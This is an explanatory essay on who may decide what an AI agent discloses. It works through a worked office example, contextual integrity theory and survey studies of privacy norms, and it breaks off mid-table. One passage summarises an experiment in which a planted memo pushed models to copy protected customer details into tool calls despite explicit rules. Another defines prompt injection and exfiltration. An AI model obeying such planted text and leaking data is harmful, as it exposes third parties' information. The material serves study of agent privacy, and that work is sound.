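# Who decides what an AI agent may disclose: sensitive information and the competing claims of users, operators, tool owners and third parties

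## Who has a claim on the information an agent holds?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as email, web search or a database, as well as by writing replies. People use agents to answer mail, arrange meetings, query company records and write software. To do this work, an agent has to read a lot of private material, and it passes some of it on. A disclosure is any transfer of information from the agent to a recipient, intended or not. A leak is a disclosure that breaks the rule or norm governing the information.

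Earlier chatbots raised the narrower worry that a model might repeat sensitive information it had memorised from its training data. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in agents, points out that developers of those chatbots could protect privacy at a single point by filtering the final answer. An agent may have passed sensitive information through several outside services before there is any answer to filter.

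The information also comes from people with different interests. The employer who installs the agent, the employee who gives it tasks, the company that runs the database and the colleague whose email it reads may each want a say in where a given fact goes. Only some of them can give the agent instructions, and those who can't may include the person the fact is about. Much of the difficulty with disclosure arises because the right to instruct an agent doesn't always come with the right to decide where a piece of information goes.

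### How text reaches the agent

A model works from its context window, which is all the text it can see at a given moment. Software around the model assembles this text. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, describes the input as a list of messages, each with a role that marks its source. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from the business that built the application, and user messages from the person using it. The model's own output goes into the list under the role "assistant", and whatever a program returns goes in under "tool". (The roles come from the edition of October 2025; OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new edition on 29 October 2026.)

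An agent's context window normally starts with the standing instructions, followed by the user's request. If the model needs something it does not have, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives the values, or arguments, for it to work on. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the window and runs the model again, repeating this until the task is done. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the instruction "reply to the first email". The agent may read the email, consult a calendar and draft an answer, and by then the window holds information from several owners. It can also hold files and memories, which are notes that the agent or its software saved in earlier sessions.

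The role labels are a poor guide to whose information is whose. In OpenAI's 2025 scheme, the user role is also a catch-all for data the application supplies to the model, so a "user message" may contain text the user never wrote. The labels are even less informative when several people share one agent. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 models and had to merge everyone's messages into a single user role, with the speakers' names as ordinary text, because the interfaces had no separate role for each person. Whatever the labels, the model receives everything as one long sequence. The programmer Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that models cannot reliably weigh instructions according to their source.

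### How information gets out

An agent discloses information most visibly in its replies to the user, and then in the emails and chat messages it sends to other people. Tool calls also disclose information, but less visibly. An agent that searches the web for a clinic's opening hours tells the search company something about somebody's health. A database query reveals which records the agent was looking for, even if it returns nothing. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) notes that many interfaces show only the final response or a short summary of the action, so the user may never see the values the agent put into the call.

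An agent can disclose private information through a web address. An address can carry extra text after the name of the page, and the server can record all of it. If an agent requests a page, loads an image or gives the user a link that they click, any private detail in the address reaches whoever runs that server. Shim and colleagues also cite research in which clicks, scrolling and navigation revealed a fact that the agent never stated.

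Lahjouji and Colaco describe how a note saved in an agent's memory during one session can resurface in a later session with a different user. *ToolMinimize* (2026), a paper on trimming tool calls, observes that when an agent hands a subtask to another agent, it typically passes on the full conversation, even if the subtask needs only a small part of it.

Attackers use the same routes. Prompt injection is text placed in material the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Exfiltration is the transfer of information to an attacker. But an agent can also leak information by any of these routes without an attacker, by including more than the task needs.

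### The parties

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, uses the word "principals" for those whose instructions the model should give weight to and on whose behalf it acts. It recognises three. The developer is the company that trains the model, here Anthropic. The operator, which OpenAI calls the "developer", is the business or person that builds or deploys a product on the model and writes its standing instructions. The user gives the agent its tasks. Anthropic assigns these roles by a party's place in the conversation, not by what kind of entity it is, so one programmer working alone can be both operator and user. OpenAI has a similar division, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users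 direct the model's work subject to both. Both companies rank their principals for cases of conflict.

Everyone else affected by a disclosure is a third party. Anthropic distinguishes people whose instructions count from people whose interests count. An agent negotiating for its user should be honest and considerate towards the other side, but it does not represent that side's interests. Tool results, search results and shared documents are information, and an instruction inside one does not bind the model. The 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec likewise gives tool output no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction delegates some.

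A data subject is the person a piece of information is about, who may be the user, a third party or the operator. The recipient is whoever the information reaches, and agents often don't know exactly who that is. OpenAI's 2025 edition says that in applications built on its models, the assistant cannot know whether there is an end user distinct from the developer, or how its output relates to what that user sees.

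The tool owner, the party that runs a service the agent calls, is both a source and a recipient of information. A company that runs a customer database supplies records to the agent, but to fetch one, the agent has to send the company a name and perhaps a reason for asking. *ToolMinimize* describes a tool operator whose tool works correctly but who keeps the arguments it receives for profiling, resale or surveillance. It also describes a party that combines arguments from several calls in one session into a profile that no single call would have exposed. So a tool owner can have a good claim that the agent should not pass the owner's data around, and also be a party to whom the agent should not send other people's data.

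### Four kinds of claim

A claim here is an interest in where information goes that other people have some reason to respect, whether or not it has legal backing. Four kinds of claim recur with agents, and they often belong to different people.

Developers' documents spell out one kind of claim, the authority to instruct the agent. It belongs to principals and concerns what the agent does. The other three kinds concern the information itself. A data subject has a claim because the information is about them and they will bear the consequences if it spreads. Someone who supplied information in confidence has a claim because they shared it on a condition. These two claims can belong to different people. If Sam's sister tells Dana in confidence that Sam is ill, the sister is the confider and Sam is the subject, and either of them might object to a disclosure that the other would allow.

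The last kind of claim is commercial. A business may have paid to collect a set of records, or it may lose money if a competitor learns a figure. Its claim may rest on a licence, a contract or just the harm that disclosure would do, though people loosely say that it "owns" the information. A commercial claim can exist even when the information, such as a price, is not about any person.

An instruction to disclose something establishes what a principal wants the agent to do, but it does not cancel the other three claims without a further argument. A good argument might be that Dana's employer owns the information, or that Sam agreed in advance.

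### Dana's meeting

Suppose Dana works in sales. Her employer has deployed an assistant linked to her email, her calendar and a customer database run by an outside vendor. A client writes to ask whether Thursday's meeting, which Dana's colleague Sam is due to attend, can move to 10 o'clock. Dana asks the assistant to handle the request.

When the assistant starts to answer the client's email, its context window also holds information from several other sources. Dana's profile includes her home address. Her calendar has a note that Sam has a medical appointment from 10 to 11, which Sam mentioned so that nobody would book that hour. The employer's standing instructions include the lowest price the employer will accept from this client and the access key to the vendor's database. The window also holds licensed records from that database.

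| Item | Who has a claim, and why | Plausible recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's home address | Dana, as its subject; anyone who lives with her, for the same reason; the employer, which keeps staff records | Dana; a map or taxi service planning her journey; the client, if they were to meet at her house |
| Sam's medical appointment | Sam, as its subject and as the person who confided it; Dana, who accepted the confidence; the employer, which needs to know when staff are free | Dana; colleagues arranging the meeting; the client, who may want a reason; the company that runs the calendar |
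| The lowest acceptable price | The employer, commercially; Dana, who needs it to negotiate | Dana; her manager; the vendor, if the assistant saves notes in the client's record; the client |
| The vendor's licensed data | The vendor, commercially; the employer, which pays to use it; the customers it describes, the client among them | Dana; colleagues whom the licence covers; the client, asking about its own record; another tool that needs a contact detail |
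| The vendor's access key | The vendor, which issued it; the employer, whose account it opens | The vendor's own server; the employer's technicians |

Only the developer, the employer and Dana can instruct the assistant. The client cannot, although the client's email reads much like a request to the assistant. Sam and the vendor cannot either, but Sam has the closest claim on the appointment, and the vendor has the main commercial claim on its records.

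The recipients vary just as much. The price would do the most damage if the client learned it, and the client is the person the assistant is writing to. The key has to reach the vendor's server every time the assistant looks something up, but nobody needs to read it to move a meeting. Sam's appointment contains two facts, that Sam is busy from 10 to 11 and that the reason is medical, and different people might properly learn one without the other.

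### Permission to see and permission to send

In this example, the assistant has legitimate access to everything in the table, which means it may see each item. Whether it may send an item also depends at least on who will receive it and for what purpose. This distinction resembles contextual integrity, a theory in which privacy depends on information flowing according to the norms of its social setting.

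Dong and colleagues base their paper on this gap. They suggest that an agent might be allowed to use a customer's occupation to route a support request but not to share it with a marketing service. Similarly, it may read an old email to summarise it but not include the email in a request to an analytics company. The usual tool permissions determine whether the agent may call a tool, but not which values it may put into the call. Dana's employer can switch the email tool on or off, but neither setting specifies whether the agent may share Sam's appointment.

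Dong and colleagues tested what models do with information they may read but not send. They gave five configurations of DeepSeek and Claude models the routine job of preparing a product offer for an invented customer, whose profile listed age, gender, income bracket and occupation. The materials included a memo, like one an outsider might plant in a launch checklist or audit note, with the claim that the tool call required those details. The researchers combined six levels of pressure in the memo with four levels of strictness in the privacy policy, for 24 sessions per configuration and 120 in all. The models copied protected details into the call in half of the sessions, with rates from 20.8% to 75.0% across configurations. When they did, they copied an average of 3.25 of the four details. Explicit restrictions did not reliably prevent this, as models still committed violations in 40 of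 the 90 sessions with such a restriction.

These figures show that a model can send a fact it was allowed to see even when an explicit rule forbids sending it. They do not estimate how often agents leak information in everyday use, because the task was narrow, the memo pushed the models towards disclosure, and the researchers captured the calls on their own machine, so nothing reached an outside service.

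Showing the agent less information would prevent some disclosures. Lahjouji and Colaco note that agents often hold broader permissions than any one task requires, and Dana's assistant does not need her home address to move a video call. Restricting access does not help much with Sam's appointment, because an assistant that could not see that Sam was busy would accept 10 o'clock. The employer could hide the reason and show only that the hour is busy, but somebody would have to know beforehand which part the task needed.

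*Purpose IR* (2026), a paper on what agents retain as they work, gives the example of a user who asks whether they have a meeting reminder. To find out, the agent may inspect a notification containing a sender's name, a time, an office location, a phone number and the full text of a message. Any of these can help it decide whether the notification is a meeting reminder, but the user asked only for a yes or no. The other details can then persist in the agent's plans, summaries and memory, where later steps or other agents may pick them up, even though the agent's reason for reading them ended once it had its answer.

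This problem is more acute for agents that serve several people. Yang and colleagues observe that such an agent may have access to more information than any one of its principals, so it has to work out what it may use, what it may disclose and to whom. Dana's assistant has only one user but is partly in this position, because it has information about Sam that the client lacks and perhaps information about the client that Sam lacks.

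Now suppose Dana also asks the assistant to tell the client why they can't do 10 o'clock. Dana is entitled to instruct the assistant, and the assistant is entitled to read her calendar. That doesn't settle whether the client may learn about the appointment, and nobody has yet asked Sam whether he minds the client knowing.

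## Is information sensitive in itself, or only relative to where it flows?

Sam told Dana about his medical appointment himself, and he would probably have to tell human resources (HR) too if he wanted paid leave. Yet most people would call the appointment sensitive because it concerns his health. Health information may be sensitive everywhere, with these disclosures as exceptions, or its sensitivity may depend on the flow, meaning who passes it to whom and on what terms. In the first case, an agent can find sensitive information by inspecting the text, but in the second it also has to identify the recipient and work out what the people involved expect of one another.

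### Lists of sensitive types

The simplest approach is to list the types of information that need protection. Some types, such as card numbers, national identity numbers and access keys, have a fixed form that a program can find by matching a pattern. Others, such as health or religion, are topics that a person or a model has to recognise. Data-protection laws also contain lists like this.

*Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) sorts a medical clinic's information into seven tiers: public, internal, basic identifiers, ordinary clinical records, sensitive clinical records (such as mental health or HIV), financial and employment. The researchers asked six models, in seven configurations, to label 105 invented documents, and compared the results with their own labels. The models chose the same tier for 78 to 86% of the documents, but named the same roles as permitted recipients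 for as few as 23%. A different choice of recipients might be defensible, but the models' answers also varied when the researchers repeated an identical labelling request five times. Between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 resulting access decisions changed, depending on the configuration. So the models were fairly good at recognising what a document contained but poor at working out who should have it, and a list of types helps only with the first task.

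A list is enough to protect the access key in Dana's assistant, because the key has a recognisable form and should only ever go to the vendor's server. Dana's home address is harder, because the assistant needs to share it to book her a taxi but shouldn't send it to the client. A filter that treats all addresses alike would get one of these cases wrong. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, accepts that a simple split between more and less sensitive information can work in a closed setting such as a hospital, where the designers know the roles and purposes in advance. An assistant with an email account rarely works in such a closed setting.

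Lists of sensitive types also omit facts from which people can infer sensitive information. Nissenbaum retells a story from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison in which a priest reveals that the first person to confess to him had committed a murder. Later, at a party, a man mentions that he was that person. Anyone who heard both remarks could infer that he was a murderer, but no list of sensitive types would include whose confession a priest heard first. Similarly, if Dana's assistant told the client that Sam was busy at 10 o'clock every Thursday until March, the client might guess that Sam was having a course of treatment.

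### Control by the person concerned

In *Privacy and Freedom* (1967), the American scholar Alan Westin defined privacy as the claim of individuals, groups and institutions to decide for themselves when, how and to what extent others receive information about them. Shmatikov, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, quotes a similar definition from the philosopher Charles Fried, "the control we have over information about ourselves". On this view, Sam decides how sensitive his appointment is, and his consent makes a disclosure acceptable.

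The view allows for both people who tell the whole office about an operation and people who tell nobody. It also gives an agent a clear rule, which is to ask Sam. But Dana's assistant may have no way of reaching him, and consent can become a formality. Online, control has mostly taken the form of "notice and choice", in which a company publishes its terms and the customer accepts them or goes elsewhere. Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, observes that customers neither read nor understand these terms, partly because companies make them hard to read. Nissenbaum objects that the approach is purely procedural, because any practice counts as respecting privacy if the company gave notice and a chance to refuse.

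People also accept many information flows that the person they describe does not control. Taxpayers have to report their earnings, and voters expect to know how their representatives voted. A defender of control can say that another interest outweighs privacy in these cases. Nissenbaum replies that this makes privacy look like an obstacle to almost everything useful, since so much of social life needs information about people to circulate. She would say that sending a tax return to the tax office involves no loss of privacy.

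### Shared ownership

Control is harder to apply when a fact belongs to more than one person. Sandra Petronio, who developed the theory of communication privacy management in 1991, proposes that people regard their private information as something they own, and that anyone they tell becomes a co-owner. Co-owners then need to agree on who else may know. If they don't, or if one of them breaks the agreement, the result is what Petronio calls boundary turbulence. For example, a man tells his doctor that he gave up smoking after heart surgery, but his daughter knows that he still smokes and has to decide whether to tell the doctor.

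Dana co-owns Sam's news in this sense. She can use it to plan the week, but she has some responsibility for where it goes next. If Sam's sister had told Dana about his illness, Sam, his sister and Dana would all have a say. In Petronio's theory, people who receive information can also feel more or less obliged to keep it private. A barber who hears a customer's life story may feel little duty to keep it quiet, while a counsellor has a legal duty. The company that runs Dana's calendar is somewhat like the barber, since it holds a fact about Sam that it never asked him for.

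The theory describes how people manage private information, but it does not settle who should prevail when co-owners disagree. It also depends on co-owners negotiating what may be shared. Sam and Dana may never have discussed whether a client could hear about the appointment, and even if they did, the assistant sees only the calendar entry. If the agent let any co-owner permit disclosure, Dana could decide for Sam, but if it needed every co-owner to agree, it would rarely be able to send an email.

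### Contextual integrity

Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, proposed judging flows of information by the norms of the social setting they belong to. She wanted to explain what was wrong with surveillance in public places, which existing theories handled badly because anyone could already see the people being watched. She built on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's "spheres of justice", the idea that different areas of social life have their own rules about who should get what. In her account, the information people gather about someone has to be appropriate to the setting, and they have to follow the setting's norms of distribution when they pass it on.

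In *Privacy in Context* (2010), Nissenbaum described all these norms using the same five parameters. Three are the parties involved: the data subject, the sender and the recipient. The fourth, the information type, is the kind of fact, such as a diagnosis or a salary. The fifth, the transmission principle, is the condition under which the information passes, for example in confidence, with the subject's consent, by legal duty or in exchange for payment. Norms specify people by roles like doctor, patient or employer. A norm can be a law or an unwritten expectation, such as the one that stops people asking colleagues what they earn.

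The transmission principle is the least familiar parameter. In *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research*, Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak (2024) looked for such principles in interviews with 54 people about fitness trackers, collecting remarks that amounted to "this flow is fine if…". Interviewees set different conditions for sharing much the same information. One would share the data with a doctor if it went no further, another thought a doctor should see only a summary, and someone else wanted lower premiums before an insurer could have it.

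Nissenbaum insists on specifying all five parameters because a change in any of them can matter. A street camera, for example, sends information to a new recipient, and the flow is no longer reciprocal because people on camera can't see who is watching them. A company might defend the camera on the grounds that passers-by could always see one another, but that only shows that the type of information is the same.

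Her procedure for judging a new practice has nine steps. The analyst first describes the practice as a set of flows, then identifies the social setting, then the subjects, senders and recipients, and then the transmission principles. The fifth step is to find the settled norms and see where the practice departs from them. In the sixth, any departure counts as a prima facie violation, so the presumption is against the practice, but a good argument can still overcome it. In the seventh, the analyst considers harms, freedom, fairness and shifts in power, and in the eighth, what these mean for the purposes of the setting. The ninth step is to recommend for or against the practice.

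This procedure relies heavily on the purposes of the setting. Suppose employers want access to medical records to hire healthy people. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would weigh the employers' gains against the patients' losses. Nissenbaum adds that patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors or stay away, which defeats the purpose of healthcare. The same reasoning can also justify disclosure without the patient's consent. For example, doctors may have to report certain infectious diseases because reporting helps to prevent illness.

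*Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, by Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, gives the current version of the procedure, in which an analyst compares a flow with the norms. If the flow conforms, the analysis ends. If it breaches a norm, or if no norm covers it (a "lacuna"), the analyst then evaluates the practice by its effects, by moral and political principles, and by the purposes of the setting.

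### The formal version

Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, translated part of the theory into logic, with Nissenbaum as a co-author. Their model consists of people in roles who send one another messages. Kafura (2009), in *Contextual Integrity*, a set of course slides, summarises how it works. The state k records who knows which facts about whom. When person p sends person q a message m, the new state is

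k′ = k ∪ ({q} × content(m)),

which means that q now knows everything in the message, in addition to whatever everyone knew before. A history of such states and actions is a "trace". The model uses temporal logic, a logic with operators for past and future, so a norm can depend on what happened earlier or require something to happen later.

Norms come in two forms, which Datta, Blocki and colleagues, in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, illustrate with HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. A positive norm states that a flow may occur if a condition holds. For example, a hospital may disclose health information for treatment. A negative norm states that a flow may occur only if a condition holds, as when a hospital needs the patient's authorisation to disclose psychotherapy notes, with a few exceptions. If P₁ to Pₘ are the positive norms that apply to a flow and N₁ to Nₙ are the negative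 ones, the flow is permitted when

(P₁ or P₂ or … or Pₘ) and (N₁ and N₂ and … and Nₙ).

An information flow must satisfy at least one positive norm and every applicable negative norm. If a hospital sends psychotherapy notes to another clinic for treatment, the flow satisfies the positive norm, but without the patient's authorisation or an exception it violates the negative norm and is forbidden. A flow that no positive norm covers is also forbidden. This rule is stricter than the informal procedure, in which a missing norm leads to further evaluation.

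Datta and colleagues found that this structure could express all of HIPAA's privacy requirements and those of a US financial-privacy law. But software could not check every condition, because some depend on the purpose of a disclosure or on what the sender believed, and computer records may contain neither. The researchers therefore proposed auditing disclosures afterwards, with people judging the conditions that software couldn't. A rule that Dana's assistant may use Sam's calendar note only for scheduling would be hard to check for the same reason.

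### Sam's appointment and three recipients

Suppose Dana's assistant knows that Sam has a medical appointment and could tell HR, Dana or the client. The table assumes ordinary office norms, which some workplaces might not follow.

| Parameter | To HR | To Dana | To the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data subject | Sam, as an employee | Sam, as a colleague | Sam, as someone the client does business with |
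| Sender | The assistant, although HR would normally hear from Sam | The assistant, reading Dana's own calendar | The assistant, writing for Dana |
| Recipient | The office that handles leave | The person Sam told | A business contact |
| Information type | The medical reason for an absence | The medical reason for a clash | The medical reason for a clash |
| Transmission principle | Normally Sam's own request for leave, which he hasn't made | In confidence, for planning meetings | None that covers the reason |
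| Result | Prima facie breach | Conforms | Prima facie breach |

The result for HR may be surprising, because HR staff routinely handle medical absences. They are suitable recipients for such information, but the sender and the transmission principle are wrong. Sam told Dana so that she could plan the week, and he may have intended to make up the hour without applying for leave. A list of job titles allowed to see health information would not account for who shared it or on what terms.

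In the client's case, whether the message is appropriate depends on how much the assistant includes. Suppose the office has a positive norm that staff may tell clients when a colleague is free, and a negative norm that a colleague's health details may go outside the company only with that colleague's consent. "Sam isn't free at 10" satisfies the positive norm, and the negative norm does not apply because the message contains no health details. "Sam has a medical appointment at 10" violates the negative norm. Leaving out the reason also serves the purposes of the setting, because colleagues would probably stop putting reasons in the calendar if they found them repeated to clients.

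Dana has asked the assistant to explain the clash, and authorisation can be a transmission principle, but it has to come from the right person. Nissenbaum's examples include a parent who consents for a child, and a judge who issues a search warrant after the police show probable cause. A police chief can order an officer to search a house, but the order does not replace the warrant. Similarly, Dana's instruction gives the assistant a task, but the norm about health details requires Sam's consent. The theory can therefore distinguish a right to instruct from a right to decide where information goes, but the norm has to specify who holds the second right.

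### Settled norms and overlapping settings

Nissenbaum concedes in her book that the basic test is "inherently conservative", since it treats any departure from established practice as a problem. She addresses this in the later steps, where a new practice can overcome this presumption against change if it serves the setting's purposes and wider values better than the old one. In 2019 she defended the presumption, arguing that settled norms usually reflect a compromise among many interests. She also acknowledged the objection that some practices are settled because they suit powerful people, and hoped that the later steps would expose such cases.

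Diamantis doubts that it would. He imagines neutral judges applying the theory to disputes between companies and their customers. If a customer won, the company would relaunch the practice in a modified form. If the company won, the practice would continue until people came to expect it and it became a norm. He also cites Nora McDonald and Andrea Forte, who argue that norm-based analysis can overlook the concerns of vulnerable people. For example, a norm of chatting about minor ailments at the office may harm someone with a stigmatised illness.

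His argument is a prediction about courts, and he concedes that every other theory of privacy may be worse. But the same thing could happen with AI agents. If assistants routinely gave clients more detail than a tactful colleague would, and people got used to it, a developer who inferred norms from common practice would eventually conclude that the assistants were following the norms.

Diamantis also argues that the theory does not determine which setting applies. Nissenbaum has compared web search with research in a library, where readers expect confidentiality. Google could answer that its users are customers, or an audience for its advertisers, and each description brings different norms. The theory also does not rank the values that an analyst should weigh in the later steps, such as freedom, security and efficiency. Settings can also overlap. Kumar and colleagues give the example of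 health insurance, which most people in the United States get through an employer, so healthcare and employment are entangled. Dana and Sam may be friends as well as colleagues, and a friend might mention the appointment where a colleague would not.

Nissenbaum's procedure allows for settings inside other settings, such as a teaching hospital within healthcare, and has the analyst start at a familiar level of generality. That helps with the client's email, which is plainly business correspondence, but less so when the parties disagree about what they are doing together. In *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems*, Tschantz and Nissenbaum (2023) reported progress on how a setting's purpose justifies its norms, but concluded that researchers still needed to better understand how settings form and what determines their purposes.

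### Norms for software agents

The theory can still be applied when the sender is a software agent, even though people have had little time to form expectations about agents, because Nissenbaum generally resists treating a new technology as a new social setting. In passages Diamantis quotes, she says a bank's customers can expect the same rules about their information online, by phone and at a branch, and she denies that social networking sites are a setting with their own rules. By the same reasoning, an email from Dana's assistant to a client is business correspondence, and the norms that would bind a human secretary are a good starting point.

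Some of an agent's information flows have no close human precedent. A secretary could look up a clinic in a printed directory without disclosing anything, but an agent that uses a search engine discloses its query. Nissenbaum wrote in 2019 that she had come to appreciate how many new practices lack a useful precursor, and that an analyst can evaluate them directly. This is reasonable, but it relies entirely on the evaluation, which Diamantis finds the least determinate part of the theory. An agent would have to make such evaluations during a task or follow rules that somebody had worked out beforehand.

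Thornton and colleagues point out that the theory can be used to judge a flow against a norm but doesn't establish what the norm should be. HIPAA limits who may see a clinical record, but it might not specify which nurse in a clinic can open which patient's file, so someone at the clinic has to decide. Thornton and colleagues conclude that an accountable person or body should write the rules and that software outside the model should enforce them.

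An agent can also misuse information without sending it anywhere new. If Dana's assistant helped her write Sam's performance review, it might describe him as unreliable because of his medical appointments, without mentioning them. Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add a sixth parameter for use, and she wrote in 2019 that she was increasingly persuaded. Her own concern was that a company can gain the use of another company's data by acquiring that company, even where rules restrict or forbid data flows between the two.

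### Secrets that are about nobody

Contextual integrity applies poorly to trade secrets, access keys and the operator's instructions in an agent's context window. Each has an owner, but none has to be about a person. Nissenbaum (2007) presented the theory as an account of the transfer of personal information, so this is more a limit on its scope than a mistake. Thornton and colleagues met the same limit when they turned the theory's five parameters into document labels. Documents in their public and internal tiers are about the organisation and have no data subject, so their system skips the check on whether the requester has an authorised relationship with the subject.

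Much of the structure still works when the information has no data subject. The lowest price that Dana's employer will accept has a sender (the employer), a recipient (Dana), a type and a transmission principle (Dana may use it in negotiation but not reveal it to the other side). The owner could naturally take the place of the data subject. Westin's definition fits this case more easily because it already gives institutions a claim over information about themselves.

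The reasons for protecting the information do not carry over so easily. A patient's claim to confidentiality rests on the patient's interests and the purposes of healthcare. The employer's claim to keep its price secret rests on competition and contract, and the client would benefit from knowing the price. An operator's instructions are harder still to judge, because an employer may have a good reason to hide its pricing strategy from clients, but if it told the assistant to steer staff away from claiming sick pay, the staff would have an interest in knowing. Ownership alone does not show which secrets deserve protection, and contextual integrity offers only an analogy for deciding.

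### How AI researchers apply the theory

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, welcome AI researchers' interest in contextual integrity but argue that existing work neglects the theory's basic tenets, which could lead to incorrect conclusions. They also criticize the experiments for overlooking the effects of small changes in a prompt's wording and of the order in which options appear. If a model's judgment of an information flow changes with the phrasing, a single judgment is weak evidence of what the model treats as appropriate.

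Reducing contextual integrity to relevance loses part of the theory. The abstract of a paper on training models with reinforcement learning, reproduced in Schneier's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity*, defines contextual integrity as "what is the appropriate information to share while carrying out a certain task". That definition suits an assistant filling in a form, where the main danger is including too much, but it centres on the task, which the user sets. While Dana only wants to move the meeting, Sam's medical reason is irrelevant and the assistant should leave it out. Once she asks the assistant to explain the clash, the task calls for that reason. If "appropriate" meant "needed for the task", her request would settle whether to disclose it, a decision the full theory leaves partly to Sam.

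Researchers also tend to stop before evaluating the norms themselves. Diamantis cites a survey, co-written by Nissenbaum, in which none of the computer science papers reviewed based its technical work on the theory's normative part. Without that part, a test can measure whether a model follows a given norm, but not whether the norm is good. That is reasonable if somebody else has examined the norm, but it is a weakness if the researchers or another model made it up.

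Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2026) have since proposed another measure in *Privacy Bias in Language Models*. They compare how appropriate various information flows are according to a model's responses with the values an auditor would expect. A gap between the two may indicate a privacy violation. The auditor must take the expected values from some source, such as a law, an organisation's policy or a survey of the people whose information is at stake.

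## Do people agree on what an agent may share?

The verdicts on Sam's appointment depended on assumed office norms, such as keeping a colleague's health details inside the company. Researchers test whether people hold such norms by describing an information flow and asking people to judge it, or by showing them an agent's message and asking whether it reveals too much.

### Vignette surveys

A vignette is a short description of an invented situation. In the simplest design, researchers vary one parameter and keep everything else the same. They might ask people to rate how acceptable it is for an assistant to tell HR why a colleague is absent, then replace HR with a client. If the ratings fall, the recipient matters. Testing five parameters this way takes a long time, so many surveys use a factorial design. A computer fills in all the parameters at random, and researchers use a statistical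 model to estimate how much each one shifted the ratings.

In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked 300 ChatGPT users in the United States to rate 30 vignettes each, in which someone shared the user's chat history. The factorial design varied the recipient, the recipient's location, the purpose, the conversations shared, the user's consent, anonymity and the removal of identifying details. Only the last three had a detectable effect on the ratings. Contextual integrity would suggest that the recipient and purpose should matter too, with different ratings for a hospital and an insurance company, or for research and advertising.

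Tran and colleagues suggest that respondents may object to any sharing of their chats, or may care about distinctions the survey left out. The survey also covered the transfer of stored conversations, whereas Dana's assistant is writing an email. The survey is therefore weak evidence that people wouldn't care whether HR or a client learned about Sam's appointment.

### Personal boundaries

An agent often has to decide not only whether to share a fact but how much of it to share. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *It's My Agent, Not Me* with 169 adults in the United States and 60 scenarios from PrivacyLens, a collection of invented situations in which sharing breaks a privacy norm. For each scenario, a model wrote nine versions of a message, combining three levels of detail with three levels of identifiability. In one scenario, someone tells a mutual friend about a survivor of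 partner violence. The least revealing version is "A friend of mine is settling into a healthier daily routine." The most revealing gives her name, where she jogs and which support meeting she attended.

Each participant took the role of sender, data subject or recipient, and some learned that the sender's AI assistant was sharing the information. Participants accepted or rejected each of the nine versions in about ten scenarios, which produced 1,650 sets of nine answers. They rejected all nine versions in 13% of the sets, accepted all nine in 15%, and accepted some but not others in the remaining 72%.

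On average, two people given the same role and scenario agreed on 59% of the versions. That is not much better than the 50% expected by chance, given that participants said yes about half the time. Individuals were not very consistent across situations either, as one person's answers in two different scenarios matched 64% of the time. An agent therefore could not learn much from a setting that described Sam only as "private" or "open".

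Participants were stricter about names and other identifiers when an AI assistant was involved, but not stricter overall. In an exploratory analysis of scenarios about someone else's information, recipients' acceptance of messages that named the subject fell by 13 to 15 percentage points when an assistant did the sharing, while their acceptance of more detailed messages that identified no one rose by 14 to 16 points. The norms for a human secretary may therefore be a good starting point for an agent, but may not apply exactly.

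*CIDER* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents the same ratings as a dataset and tests whether 12 models can predict a person's answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 61.9% right with no information about the person, and 72.5% when given their answers to six other scenarios. In one failure, it predicted that a participant would reject every version of a message in which a coach tells a friend about an athlete's medical problem. The participant, who was playing the sender, had accepted them all. The model's answer was still arguably a better guide than the participant's to what a coach should disclose.

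### PrivacyAlign

In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge messages that agents had written. Their dataset has 1,350 scenarios and 3,516 annotations from 599 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The annotators had university degrees, spoke fluent English and lived in more than 20 countries.

Three language models invented the scenarios, each with a story, an instruction from a user, a series of tool results that mix sensitive facts with useful ones, and some memories from earlier sessions. The researchers ran an agent on each scenario and kept those in which a model judged that the agent had leaked information. All three models then wrote candidate messages and judged them. The researchers kept a pair only if all three models judged both messages sensible and at least one a leak, and a majority agreed on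 which was better. Because of this filtering, the dataset cannot be used to estimate how often agents leak information, and it probably omits many of the borderline cases on which people would disagree most.

Annotators read the story, the instruction and the two messages. They marked whether each message leaked sensitive information or omitted something relevant, chose the better message and explained their choice. In one scenario, an aid worker asks an agent to email a logistics officer a list of households that need extra rations, with their family sizes and registration numbers. One message contains only the list, while the other also describes medical signs of malnutrition in named families. All three annotators preferred the first message.

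Tamber and colleagues report how often pairs of annotators agreed, along with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Judgment | Agreement between annotators | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Does this message leak sensitive information? | 78.4% | 0.56 |
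| Does it omit relevant information? | 75.8% | 0.12 |
| Which message is better? | 78.1% | 0.61 |

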